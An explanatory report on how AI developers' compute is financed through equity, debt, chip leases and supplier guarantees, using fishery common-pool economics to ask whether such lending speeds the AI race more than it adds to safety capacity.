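# Financing AI developers with compute and capital, and its effect on the AI race

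## What is lent to AI developers, and how to state the question

AI developers are the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train models, study them and run them for customers. Much of this compute, and much of the money to pay for it, comes from outside these companies. Chipmakers buy shares in their own customers, cloud companies rent out machines on seven- to ten-year contracts, investment funds lend to companies that exist only to own chips, and a few donors have put in money because they wanted AI to be safer.

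This financing matters to people other than the financiers because developers are in a race. Each gains by being first or ahead, so each has a reason to use extra compute to build more capable systems sooner. Developers can also use the same compute to add to safety capacity, meaning the people, machines, knowledge and procedures that lower the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. A lender who cares about safety therefore has to ask whether a loan will speed up the race more than it adds to safety capacity. The same question applies to loans already made.

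### Why developers do not pay as they go

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest picture, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO) of shares. Compute is its largest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Sales did not cover these costs until very recently. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025.

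Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and made its first operating profit in the second quarter. It can now pay for the compute it is using, but it is not clear that it can pay for the compute it has on order. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. This estimate is too high for the early years because it spreads most of the contracts evenly over their terms, whereas real payments start low and rise. Even so, somebody has to build the sites and buy the chips before the customers arrive, and many lenders are wary of lending to a young company on its own.

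### The forms of finance

Input finance is credit, subsidies or goods in kind that let a producer get more of an input. Here the input is compute, and the finance comes in six main forms.

- Equity is money in exchange for shares. The developer never has to pay it back; the investor hopes that the shares will rise and may get votes. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was to take $10 billion of stock through the private placement in that offering, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports.
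- Debt is money that the borrower must repay with interest, often with some asset as collateral. CoreWeave, a cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips, one of several cases in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability*. A convertible note is a debt that the holder can swap for shares. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic this way between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, who traced Anthropic's deals through other companies' filings.
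- In a chip lease, somebody else owns the chips and the developer pays rent for a fixed term.
- A backstop is a third party's promise to pay what a borrower or tenant owes if it cannot. No money moves on the day of signing, but the borrower gets a lower interest rate, or gets a loan that lenders would otherwise refuse.
- Compute in kind is machine time or hardware in place of cash. The supplier may give it away, discount it, or take shares or later payment in return.
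- A grant is a gift, usually for a stated purpose.

"Lending" is a convenient but loose word for all of this, because not all of it has to be repaid. The developer must repay debt and pay rent. It must repay a convertible note unless the holder swaps the note for shares, and it must repay compute provided in kind only if the contract says so. It owes nothing on a backstop unless the guarantor has to pay and the developer has promised to reimburse the guarantor. Equity holders and grant givers have no claim to repayment.

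Real deals mix the forms. Amazon has also opened a credit facility to Anthropic that grows as Amazon delivers compute, and Anthropic draws on it by issuing convertible notes or shares. AMD, a rival of Nvidia, reversed the usual direction in 2025: if OpenAI buys six gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches $600, OpenAI may buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. That amounts to a discount on chips, paid in the seller's stock. (A gigawatt is a measure of the electricity a site can draw, and the industry uses it as a rough measure of compute.)

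### One deal, step by step

In June 2026 two American investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, financed about $35 billion of chips for Anthropic. In its press release, Apollo (2026) called this the largest private financing ever executed. The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with the chip designer Broadcom.

Broadcom disclosed in its quarterly report that on 8 June it arranged for an "investor partner" to take on agreements to buy racks of chips and the leases under which an unnamed "customer" would use them. In a joint announcement the next day, Apollo (2026), Broadcom and Blackstone identified the customer as Anthropic and said the racks are to supply more than one gigawatt of compute.

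The partner is a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold these chips and the debts that pay for them. It raised its money in four layers. The fullest account, 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, is in Chinese and relays reporting by Bloomberg. It gives the following terms.

| Layer | Amount | Return to the investor | Support beyond the rent and the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A1 debt, sold to banks | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Broadcom |
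| Class A2 debt, sold to insurers and other institutions | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Class B debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None |
| Equity, from Apollo's unit Atlas SP | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left over | None |

The vehicle draws the money over several years, as the racks are installed. Some investors stayed out because money lent in stages can earn a lower yield, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. The vehicle pays its lenders with the rent it receives from Anthropic over five-year terms. The resale value of the chips is a second source of repayment.

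Separate debt pays for the buildings that house the chips. Business Standard identifies five sites, two in Texas and one each in New York, Louisiana and Indiana, whose developers raised over $15 billion in bonds for construction. The tenant at each site is Fluidstack, a cloud company that works with Anthropic. Because Fluidstack is small, Google promised to repay the bondholders if Fluidstack defaults or goes bankrupt. The promise takes effect only once a site is running and Fluidstack's lease has begun, so the bondholders and the site's developer bear the risk that construction fails or runs late. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management, who buys debt of this kind, told the paper that for most issuers he is in effect taking the credit risk of the largest technology companies.

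If Anthropic stops paying rent, then after a set period the vehicle sells the chips or Broadcom takes over the lease. If the sale brings in less than the vehicle owes the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom pays them the whole difference. The class B lenders and Atlas SP have no such guarantee. As an invented example, suppose the vehicle still owes $20 billion to the A lenders and $4.5 billion to the B lenders. If the chips sell for $14 billion, the A lenders take all of it, Broadcom adds $6 billion, and the B lenders and the owner get nothing. If the chips sell for $22 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B lenders recover $2 billion. If Anthropic's failure causes Fluidstack to fail too, Google makes payments on the buildings.

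Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of class A debt, presumably because Anthropic will have paid some rent before the last racks arrive. The exposure rises as racks are installed and falls as Anthropic pays.

The large losses would therefore fall on two companies that make money when Anthropic uses more of their chips, which is also why the finance is cheap. Lenders of the A2 money accepted 5.75% because they relied on Broadcom's credit, while lenders of the B debt, who relied on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips, wanted 8.5%. Some of the gap reflects the B debt's lower rank, but some is a subsidy from a supplier to a customer.

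### How large the finance has become

The June deal is a small part of what Anthropic has signed. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the updated prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030. A further $150 billion to $175 billion has no fixed dollar commitment.

Other reports give lower totals, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains most of the difference. The version of the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October left the total blank. In September, Reuters had reported at least $518 billion, based on an earlier confidential draft, and said Anthropic must pay about 80% of it whether or not it uses the compute. MarketWatch added up contracts with quite different terms to get a total of up to $807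 billion. The $900.9 billion figure is more recent than these and comes from Anthropic itself.

None of these totals measures lending, because a purchase commitment is a promise by Anthropic to pay and only some of the contracts are leases. Tom's Hardware puts the rent on the Broadcom leases at about $161.2 billion before interest, which suggests that the $35 billion vehicle is a first instalment. Apollo and its partners also describe it that way, and they intend their platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

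Anthropic is not short of cash either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi estimates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before the IPO. That is about a seventh of the commitments.

Several of the companies that Anthropic will pay also own part of it. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion and Google about $114.5 billion for cloud computing, while Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. This is usually called circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer who spends the money on the supplier's goods. Liu and Mishra's *Who's paying whom?* cites a central bank's finding that 55.2% of investment in AI firms came from other AI firms. The paper also claims that Nvidia's deals speed up the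 build-out of AI, but it doesn't measure this effect. A safety-minded lender most needs to check that claim.

Nvidia is the largest single case. In August 2026 it set up financing platforms with six financial institutions, including the asset manager BlackRock, to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). A week later it agreed to support a data centre in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which is owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing the data centre, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years.

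Reports of the Ohio guarantee differ because the terms changed. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described talks about a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, with another $350 billion to finance chips. The agreement that Nvidia disclosed to the US securities regulator on 17 August caps its payments at $105 billion and covers about 4.25 gigawatts. Articles from October that mention $105 billion are repeating the August figure. The guarantee seems to have shrunk mainly because it covers less of the site, since the amount per gigawatt barely changed, from $25 billion in the July talks to $24.7 billion in the agreement. Nvidia has the option to extend its support to a further 3.8 gigawatts.

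Under the guarantee described in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026), each lease has a minimum value. If OpenAI fails to pay, through insolvency or otherwise, SB Energy leases or sells the building to someone else, and Nvidia pays any shortfall between the proceeds and that minimum. Nvidia can also take over the lease. OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for whatever it pays, though a bankrupt OpenAI might not be able to. The guarantee begins when a lease begins and the building is ready, which Nvidia expects from 2028. It can last 20 years, but ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

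In return, Nvidia will be the exclusive chip supplier at the site. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring in as much as $200 billion of revenue. He denies that the deal is circular. Nvidia may never have to pay anything under its promise, but the promise helps OpenAI get a site it might not have got on its own credit.

### The test, and a loan to try it on

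Each of these deals gives a developer more compute, or cheaper or earlier compute. Whether a deal was good for safety depends on whether the loan adds more to aggregate capability growth than to safety capacity, compared with no loan.

"Aggregate" means across all developers, because rivals may respond to the borrower's new compute. "Compared with no loan" means the lender isn't credited with what would have happened anyway. This matters for a borrower like Anthropic, because if one financier declines, another may well step in, though perhaps less readily since credit tightened late in 2026. Orders for Anthropic's shares came to nearly seven times the number on sale, according to Asianet Newsable.

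The real contracts are too complicated to reason about easily, so a simple hypothetical loan is useful. Three equal developers each have 100 units of compute. Each uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for serving customers. A lender offers one of them 10 more units of compute. The loan grows in proportion to the borrower's own compute, so if the borrower's 100 units become 200, the 10 become 20. In return, the lender asks the borrower to use 5 of the 10 units for safety. The borrower may use the other 5 as it likes.

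The division into 50, 5 and 45 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. At least two thirds of the 2026 spending went on training, research and internal use. The estimate does not separate safety research from the rest, so it provides no basis for the 5 units for safety.

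In the most favourable case, the borrower honours the request, the other 5 units go to capability research, and the rivals do not respond. Across the three developers, compute for capability research rises from 150 units to 155, and compute for safety rises from 15 to 20. Both rise by 5 units, but this is a 33% increase for safety and only 3% for capability research, so the loan looks much better in percentages than in units. Both calculations are correct, but they support different conclusions because capability growth and safety capacity have no common unit. Capability research produces more capable systems sooner, while safety work may produce ways of finding and preventing failures. Chip counts measure what goes into each and are a poor guide to what comes out. The 5 units for safety achieve very little if the borrower has nobody to use them, and a large percentage rise may only mean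 that the starting figure was tiny.

What people care about in the end is the chance of serious harm, so the better final measure is risk. (The risk in question is harm from AI systems; a borrower's default is a different matter.) Write ΔC for the capability growth that the loan adds across all developers and ΔS for the safety capacity it adds. For a small loan, the change in risk is roughly

ΔR ≈ a·ΔC − b·ΔS

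where *a* is the risk that one more unit of capability growth brings and *b* is the risk that one more unit of safety capacity removes. The loan lowers risk if b·ΔS is larger than a·ΔC. In the favourable case ΔC and ΔS are both 5 if one counts in compute, so everything depends on whether a unit of compute for safety removes more risk than a unit for capability research adds.

Nobody can measure *a* or *b*, but anyone who compares the two effects has already assumed some rate of exchange between them. Counting units assumes that *a* and *b* are equal. Comparing percentages in the example assumes that a unit of safety research is worth ten units of capability research. Writing the risk down makes the lender state which rate it is using.

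Measuring risk also captures effects that both counts miss. A loan might leave the totals unchanged and still move a careless developer into the lead. It might bring a dangerous capability forward by a few months, leaving less time for everyone preparing for it, including people who never borrowed anything. If the borrower publishes its safety work, that work can lower the risk from all three developers, not just from the borrower's own systems.

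A lender can estimate ΔC and ΔS separately and then calculate the break-even rate, ΔC/ΔS. This rate is how many times as much a unit of safety research must reduce risk as a unit of capability research increases it for the loan to leave risk unchanged. In the favourable case the rate is 1. If the loan added 8 units to capability research and 2 to safety research, the rate would be 4, and the lender would need to believe that safety research is much more valuable before signing.

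## Why cheaper inputs can deplete a shared resource

Economists studying fisheries worked out how cheap finance can do harm. A fishery is a common-pool resource, which *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines as a resource that is costly to close off and that leaves less for others whenever one user takes from it. A loan for a bigger boat helps the borrower, but it can destroy more value than it creates, because part of the extra catch would otherwise have gone to other fishers.

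### Gordon's fishery

The best-known version of this idea is Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" of 1968, but the economists Gordon and Scott usually get the credit for stating the theory in the mid-1950s (Feeny, Berkes and colleagues, 1990). H. Scott Gordon came to it through fieldwork in 1951, when a Canadian government board hired him to survey Prince Edward Island's fishing industry. Lobster landings there had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, according to Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*.

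Gordon explained that a fisherman decides whether to join a fishery by looking at the average catch, but the benefit to the fishery depends on how much one more boat adds to the total. Suppose ten boats catch 10 tonnes of lobster each. An eleventh boat joins, lobsters become scarcer, and each boat's catch falls to 9.5 tonnes. The newcomer catches 9.5 tonnes but raises the total by only 4.5 tonnes, from 100 to 104.5. If running a boat costs as much as 8 tonnes of lobster sells for, the newcomer makes a profit, but the fishery as a whole loses the value of 3.5 tonnes. Boats keep joining until the average catch is worth only as much as a boat costs to run.

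Economic rent is the income a resource's owner has left after paying for labour and equipment. In a fishery without an owner, nobody protects that income, and competition uses it up. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most of what people call overexploitation to the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". He proposed property rights as the remedy. Later researchers, especially Elinor Ostrom, found many communities that set their own rules to limit how much people take.

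### Three users and a subsidy

Gordon had a crowd of boats in mind. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so it is useful to let the number of users vary. Suppose N users share a resource. User i puts in effort xᵢ, and X is the total effort of all users. Each unit of effort costs c and brings a return of a − bX, which falls as total effort grows. (These *a* and *b* have nothing to do with the *a* and *b* in the formula for risk.) User i's profit is

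xᵢ(a − bX) − c·xᵢ

One more unit of effort brings this user a − bX, but it also lowers the return by b on each of the xᵢ units that the user already has at work. User i therefore stops where

a − bX − b·xᵢ = c

Adding up this condition over all N users gives N(a − c) = (N + 1)bX, so total effort is

X = N/(N + 1) × (a − c)/b

A single owner would consider how each added unit lowers the return on all X units, and would stop where a − 2bX = c. This gives the joint optimum, X = (a − c)/2b. The formulas differ because each separate user ignores the loss that falls on the others. As N grows, total effort approaches (a − c)/b, where the return equals the cost and nobody makes a profit, as in Gordon's crowded fishery.

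Suppose there are three users, with a = 100, b = 1 and c = 40, and a lender subsidises credit so that a unit of effort costs the borrower 30. The true cost is still 40, because the lender pays the other 10.

| Case | Total effort | Return per unit | Total profit at the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 30 | 70 | 900 |
| Three separate users, no subsidy | 45 | 55 | 675 |
| Subsidy for one user | 47.5 | 52.5 | about 594 |
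| Subsidy for all three users | 52.5 | 47.5 | about 394 |
| Subsidy for all three, with an enforced cap of 30 | 30 | 70 | 900 |

Users already put in too much effort without the subsidy, and the subsidy moves them further from the optimum. It raises their effort to 52.5 units, although effort beyond 50 units reduces the total catch. They still welcome the subsidy because their profit, including the subsidy, rises from 675 to about 919, but the lender spends 525 to provide that gain of 244. Demand from borrowers is therefore poor evidence that the finance does any good overall.

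If only one user gets the subsidy, that user's effort rises from 15 to 22.5. The other two each cut back from 15 to 12.5 because the resource has become less rewarding, so total effort rises by only 2.5. A lender who looked only at the borrower would see an increase of 7.5, three times the increase in total effort.

A cap changes the result because the cap, rather than the cost of effort, now determines total effort. All three users would like to exceed the cap with or without the subsidy, so the subsidy gives them 300 without affecting the resource. This works only if the cap is below what the users would otherwise choose, so a cap of 60 would have no effect. The subsidy also makes the cap harder to enforce. If each user is allowed 10 units, a user who slightly exceeds that limit gains about 20 per extra unit without the subsidy and 30 with it.

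### Credit and property rights in real fisheries

In this example, cheap credit only makes fishing cheaper. But a lower interest rate also makes it more attractive to leave fish in the sea to breed, because money in the bank earns less. Noack and Costello (2022), in *Credit Markets, Property Rights, and the Commons*, put both effects into one model and tested it on most of the world's commercial fisheries. The figures here come from that working paper. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Noack and Costello (2024), has the same title and central finding.

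In the model, a country controls a share γ of a fish stock and other countries control the rest. The country chooses k, the share of the fish within its reach that it catches, which depends on how much it spends on boats and gear. In slightly simplified notation, its best choice satisfies

1/k = r + γV/(1 − H)

The left side is the gain from catching a little more now. On the right, r is the cost of capital, and the other term is the value of the future catches the country gives up. H is the share of the stock that all countries together catch in the period. V is the weight the country gives to the future, which rises when the interest rate falls.

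Cheaper credit therefore makes boats cheaper, but it also makes future catches worth more today. When γ is close to zero, other countries will take whatever fish this one leaves, so only the cheaper boats matter and the country fishes more. When γ is close to one, the country keeps the fish it leaves, and the higher value of future catches can outweigh the cheaper boats, so that it fishes less. For a sole owner of a stock that regrows at a middling rate (0.5 on the model's scale), the equation gives a catch of about 56% of the stock per period at an interest rate of 25%, and about 52% at 5%.

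This result doesn't carry over directly to a targeted loan. The sole owner fishes less because the same interest rate governs both the cost of boats and the value of waiting. If the general rate stays at 25% and a lender offers 5% for boats only, r falls, V stays the same, and the catch rises to about 59%. Noack and Costello don't discuss this case, but it is the closer parallel to chip finance, because Broadcom's guarantee makes chips cheaper for Anthropic without making Anthropic more patient.

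To test the model, Noack and Costello assembled data on 4,692 fish stocks in 130 countries from 1960 to 2012. They measured fishing by the share of each stock that a country caught, relative to the share that would give the largest sustainable catch. This is more reliable than raw catch figures, which can fall because a stock has collapsed even while boats are fishing harder.

The measure of property rights comes from the exclusive economic zones, which give each coastal country control of the sea up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. The zones cover about 90% of fish stocks, but they give countries much more control over some species than others. Mexico's rights score the maximum of 1 for spiny lobsters, which stay in place, and 0.42 for yellowfin tuna, which swim in and out of the zone. This variation in rights is plausibly unrelated to how heavily people were already fishing each stock,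 because the negotiations that created the zones were largely about minerals and energy, and fishing policy did not determine where each species lives.

The effect of credit is harder to isolate, because a growing economy may demand both more loans and more fish. Noack and Costello controlled for national income and for fixed differences between stocks, countries and years. In a second method, they predicted a country's credit from how much its foreign lenders were lending elsewhere. A rise or fall in that lending should affect the country's credit for reasons unrelated to its own fisheries.

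In the main estimate, a 1% increase in credit to the private sector raises the rate of fishing by 0.16% where rights are insecure and lowers it by 0.29% where they are secure. The foreign-lending method gives larger effects, a 0.94% rise and a 0.41% fall. Fully secure rights reduce fishing by 38% in the main estimate. Declaring a zone had no detectable effect on average, and the benefit appears only when the estimate accounts for which fish stay inside the zone.

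The difference between secure and insecure stocks is more robust than the rise in fishing under insecure rights. The difference is statistically significant in seven of the eight versions that Noack and Costello report in their main results, and the rise is significant in five. The rise loses significance when they restrict the data to the mostly rich countries of the OECD or to the most valuable species, and when they use credit to farming, forestry and fishing in place of all private credit. This narrower measure of credit is the closest to actual loans to fishermen, but it covers far fewer years.

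An earlier draft, *Credit Market Development and Resource Extraction* (Noack and Costello, 2018), used interest rates, which are closer to the price of a loan. In that draft, a 1% fall in the lending rate raised fishing by 0.10% under open access and lowered it by 0.15% under secure rights. The draft measured property rights differently, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with the later ones, but the pattern is the same.

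Credit seems to affect fish stocks by financing boats. Noack and Costello matched 27,132 fishing vessels to the kinds of fish they pursue, and found that 1% more credit increases the fleet that targets open-access stocks by about 0.3% but has roughly no effect on the fleet that targets secure stocks. Of the evidence here, this finding bears most closely on fishing subsidies, although the study covered general credit and did not test subsidies. A subsidy for building boats is like the loan for boats only, because it makes fishing cheaper and gives nobody a reason to wait. It would therefore probably enlarge fleets wherever nothing else limits the catch.

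They then used their estimates to simulate changes in fisheries worldwide. In 2012, countries were fishing 54% of stocks at unsustainable rates. Raising credit everywhere to the US level would reduce this to 50%, because the gains for stocks with secure rights slightly outweigh the losses for those without. Fully secure rights would reduce it to 46%. Both changes together would reduce it to 36%, a larger drop than the two separate reductions combined.

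Credit can also help without secure rights. Noack and Costello cite earlier work in which better credit reduced fishing under open access because it let people invest in other livelihoods. They also cite a study in which loans with environmental standards reduced deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. In both cases the effect depended on what borrowers did with the money.

### What AI developers might be depleting

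Applying the fishery example to AI requires identifying the resource that corresponds to the fish. Chips are scarce, and two developers cannot use the same chip at once, but unlike the fish, chips are easy to keep from anyone who doesn't pay. The contracts described earlier specify in detail who may use which machines. A subsidised borrower may outbid a rival, which matters when estimating how much compute a loan adds in total, but this is ordinary competition for a private good. Garrido-Merchán includes compute among the parts of AI that a community can hold in common. That makes sense for publicly funded machines that many researchers share, but much less sense for a data centre that OpenAI leases for 20 years.

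The time left for safety work is a better example of a shared resource. Suppose that researchers need three years to learn how to control a certain kind of system, and that the first developer will build one in four. If a loan lets that developer build it in two, everyone loses two years, including rivals who never borrowed anything, and the system arrives a year before researchers know how to control it. No developer can save its own share of the time for later. The comparison is imperfect because safety researchers don't use up time the way fishing uses up fish. They can all use the same month, and only faster capability growth reduces the time they have.

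Tolerable risk can be used up in a similar way. Suppose a society will accept a 3% chance per year of a catastrophe from AI. If three developers each independently cause a 1% chance, the total is just under 3%, almost the whole allowance. If one of them doubles its risk, the other two must each cut theirs to about half to stay within the allowance. Each developer's risk leaves less room for the others, and without a regulator nobody needs permission to take some. Unlike a fish stock, the allowance is a judgement about what is acceptable. People can disagree about its size, and developers can exceed it without noticing.

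Time and tolerable risk are the shared resources that a lender should worry about. In a fishery, the return on a unit of effort falls as total effort grows. In the example with three users, it falls from 70 to 55 to 47.5, which eventually stops the users from adding more effort. But a developer's revenue does not fall because the world has less time to prepare or because a catastrophe has become more likely, and a faster developer may well earn more. In this respect AI is worse than a fishery, and closer to a factory that pollutes a river but draws its own water upstream.

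Noack and Costello's model also suggests that an AI developer would have secure rights if it knew it could spend another year on safety without losing its place to a rival. Cheap capital could then make waiting more affordable. A developer that waits without this assurance is like a country that leaves tuna in the sea for its neighbours to catch.

### Where the analogy fails

A loan of compute can add to the shared resource as well as deplete it, because compute can produce safety knowledge, whereas a fishing boat cannot make fish. This knowledge grows with use, and publishing it lets every developer benefit without reducing anyone's supply. Garrido-Merchán notes that storing, checking and maintaining knowledge still takes scarce labour and machines, so safety capacity can only partly be shared in this way.

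This makes the case for lending stronger than it looks in the fishery. Suppose one of the three fishers could pay to restock the sea. That fisher would bear the whole cost but, if all three fish equally, get only a third of the benefit. They would therefore restock too little, for the same reason that all three fish too much. A subsidy for restocking would correct this, while a subsidy for boats would worsen the overfishing. But with compute, the same chips can be used for either purpose. In the illustrative loan, 5 of the 10 units correspond to restocking and the other 5 to a bigger boat.

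Catastrophes also differ from overfishing in their timing. A fish stock usually shrinks visibly over years and may recover if fishing stops. A single AI accident could be so large that there is no later chance to do better. A small loan then does harm by raising the probability of a disaster, and that increase may have no visible effect for years. Lenders therefore cannot start with a little finance, watch for damage and adjust, as a fishery manager can by watching the stock.

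*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) comes closer to this, with a model of whether AI researchers follow ethics guidelines when doing so requires a sacrifice and nobody enforces them. Despite the paper's title, nobody in the model extracts a resource. Researchers work in groups, and each starts with the same endowment and may give up a fraction of it to cooperate. Everyone in a group is safe if enough members cooperate; otherwise, they may all lose part of their endowments. The probability and size of that loss represent the risk as the researchers perceive it.

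Suppose each member of a group of three starts with 1, gives up 0.1 to cooperate, and loses 0.5 on average if fewer than two members cooperate. A member who expects exactly one of the others to cooperate does better by cooperating too, ending up with 0.9 instead of 0.5. A member who expects both others to cooperate does better by not cooperating, ending up with 1 instead of 0.9. If neither of the others will cooperate, a member who cooperates ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.5. Cooperating therefore benefits a member only when that member's choice decides the outcome, which is rarely the case in a large group.

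LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 researchers in groups of up to 20. At each step, one researcher compared payoffs with another and tended to copy whoever was doing better, with some random switching. Cooperation did best where it required little sacrifice, groups were small, few cooperators were needed, and researchers thought failure was likely and would bring large losses. In large groups, cooperation could collapse even when it required little sacrifice. Their five lessons are to reduce the sacrifice cooperation requires, work in small groups, let people join voluntarily, estimate the risks accurately, and avoid bundling many demands into one agreement.

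For a lender, the cost of cooperation matters most. LaCroix and Mohseni include in this cost the lucrative work that a researcher turns down. A loan that makes capability research more profitable therefore raises the cost, while a loan that pays for safety work lowers it, and one loan can do both. The finding about small groups is harder to apply to catastrophic AI. In the model, a group that fails harms only itself, so a careful group can prosper next to a reckless one. A careful group of AI developers, however, would share the consequences of a catastrophe caused by an outsider. LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that people who say they will cooperate do so, and they describe their results as tentative hypotheses that need evidence.

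Fishing also has no prize for coming first, whereas the first AI developer may take most of the market or a lasting technical lead. This could reverse one of the results above. In the fishery model, two users cut back when the third got a subsidy, which offset two thirds of the added effort. A developer that sees a rival pull ahead may speed up instead, making the total effect larger than the effect on the borrower. It may also give up if the gap is too wide. The fishery model can't show which will happen because it includes no reward for rank, so economists have built separate models for AI races.

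These differences affect the result about caps less than the other results. If a common rule limited the three developers to the 150 units they already use for capability research, the borrower in the loan example could still put 5 of the new units into safety, but could use the other 5 only to serve customers or support more safety work. ΔC would then be zero, and the loan would be worth making if the safety work had any value. Without the rule, ΔC is 5, or more if the rivals speed up.

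A rule of this kind would have to meet the same conditions as a catch limit. It would have to be strict enough to restrict what developers would otherwise do, and somebody would have to check how they use their compute, since cheap compute makes cheating more profitable. It would also have to cover every serious competitor. A limit that one country imposed on its own developers would miss competitors elsewhere, just as a catch limit in Mexico's zone misses much of the yellowfin tuna stock at any given time.

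## Estimating how much compute and speed a loan adds

Where no common rule limits capability research, the speed that a loan adds depends on whether the borrower would have found the money elsewhere, whether the money increases total compute or only moves it between users, and how much research speeds up with more compute.

### Would somebody else have paid?

The additionality of a loan is the part of its effect that would not have happened without it. This may be very small for a popular developer. Given the demand for shares in Anthropic's IPO, ordinary investors would have bought any shares that a safety-minded investor did not. A safety-minded investor can therefore argue that its money does not speed up the developer, and that taking the place of ordinary investors gives it some influence over the developer.

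The argument that a developer could have replaced one funder with another is weakest for early money. A developer without revenue has few potential funders, and their money pays for the results that persuade later ones. If the first loan comes a year late, later loans may be late too. High demand for Anthropic's shares in 2026 is not evidence that Anthropic could have replaced an investor in its first year.

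Cheap loans are also hard to replace in full. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Its unsecured bonds were yielding about 17.5% in early December 2026, while it expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan secured by Nvidia chips, according to Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. Over five years, the same yearly payment finances about 28% more chips at 7.5% than at 17.5%. If a borrower's only alternative to a 7.5% loan is a 17.5% loan, and it can afford the same payment either way, it would have bought 78% of the chips without the cheaper loan, so the cheaper loan's additionality is 22%.

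A well-known lender may attract others, who assume that it has checked the borrower carefully. Bond prices give an indirect indication of how much a company's name matters to investors. Over three months, the extra yield that investors wanted rose by 0.61 percentage points for Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon, and by 2.9 points for a campus that Galaxy leases to CoreWeave. But the tenants' rent repays the debt, so a lender's name probably matters less than a tenant's.

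A loan may add to the finance available to the industry even if the borrower could easily have found another lender, because that other lender still has its money and may lend it to one of the borrower's rivals. Buying or insuring an old loan can have the same effect. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*, banks often pass 20% to 50% of a data-centre loan's risk to insurers, which lets the banks lend more. The Dutch bank ING has put about $500 million of such loans up for sale. If a fund bought them, ING could use the proceeds to finance new chips, even though the fund itself would only be taking over existing loans.

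### The credit squeeze of late 2026

A loan's additionality depends on what would happen if the financier stayed away, and many financiers stayed away in October 2026. On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He expected most of the 200 or more neoclouds to fail or merge, according to ITPro's *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns*.

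Musk had a commercial interest in the claim, because his company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds in renting out chips. He was contrasting their troubles with SpaceX's own $40 billion of chip financing. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts 'Guppy-Level Death' for Cloud Rivals* notes that he gave no lending figures, and that SpaceX's filing the next day described a binding commitment to a lease that had not yet closed.

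Lenders describe something milder. In Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, more than 30 bankers, money managers and others involved in data-centre finance all said that raising cash had become significantly harder within months. Some feared that customers would use their right to cancel if a site was late. A large European bank was close to its limit for the sector, and some insurers had reached theirs.

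By 9 November some banks were reluctant to lend even with a guarantee from a leading technology company, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). A few weeks earlier they had been eager for such deals. A backstop like Broadcom's protects lenders against a weak borrower, but it helps little when they already hold as much of Broadcom's risk as they want.

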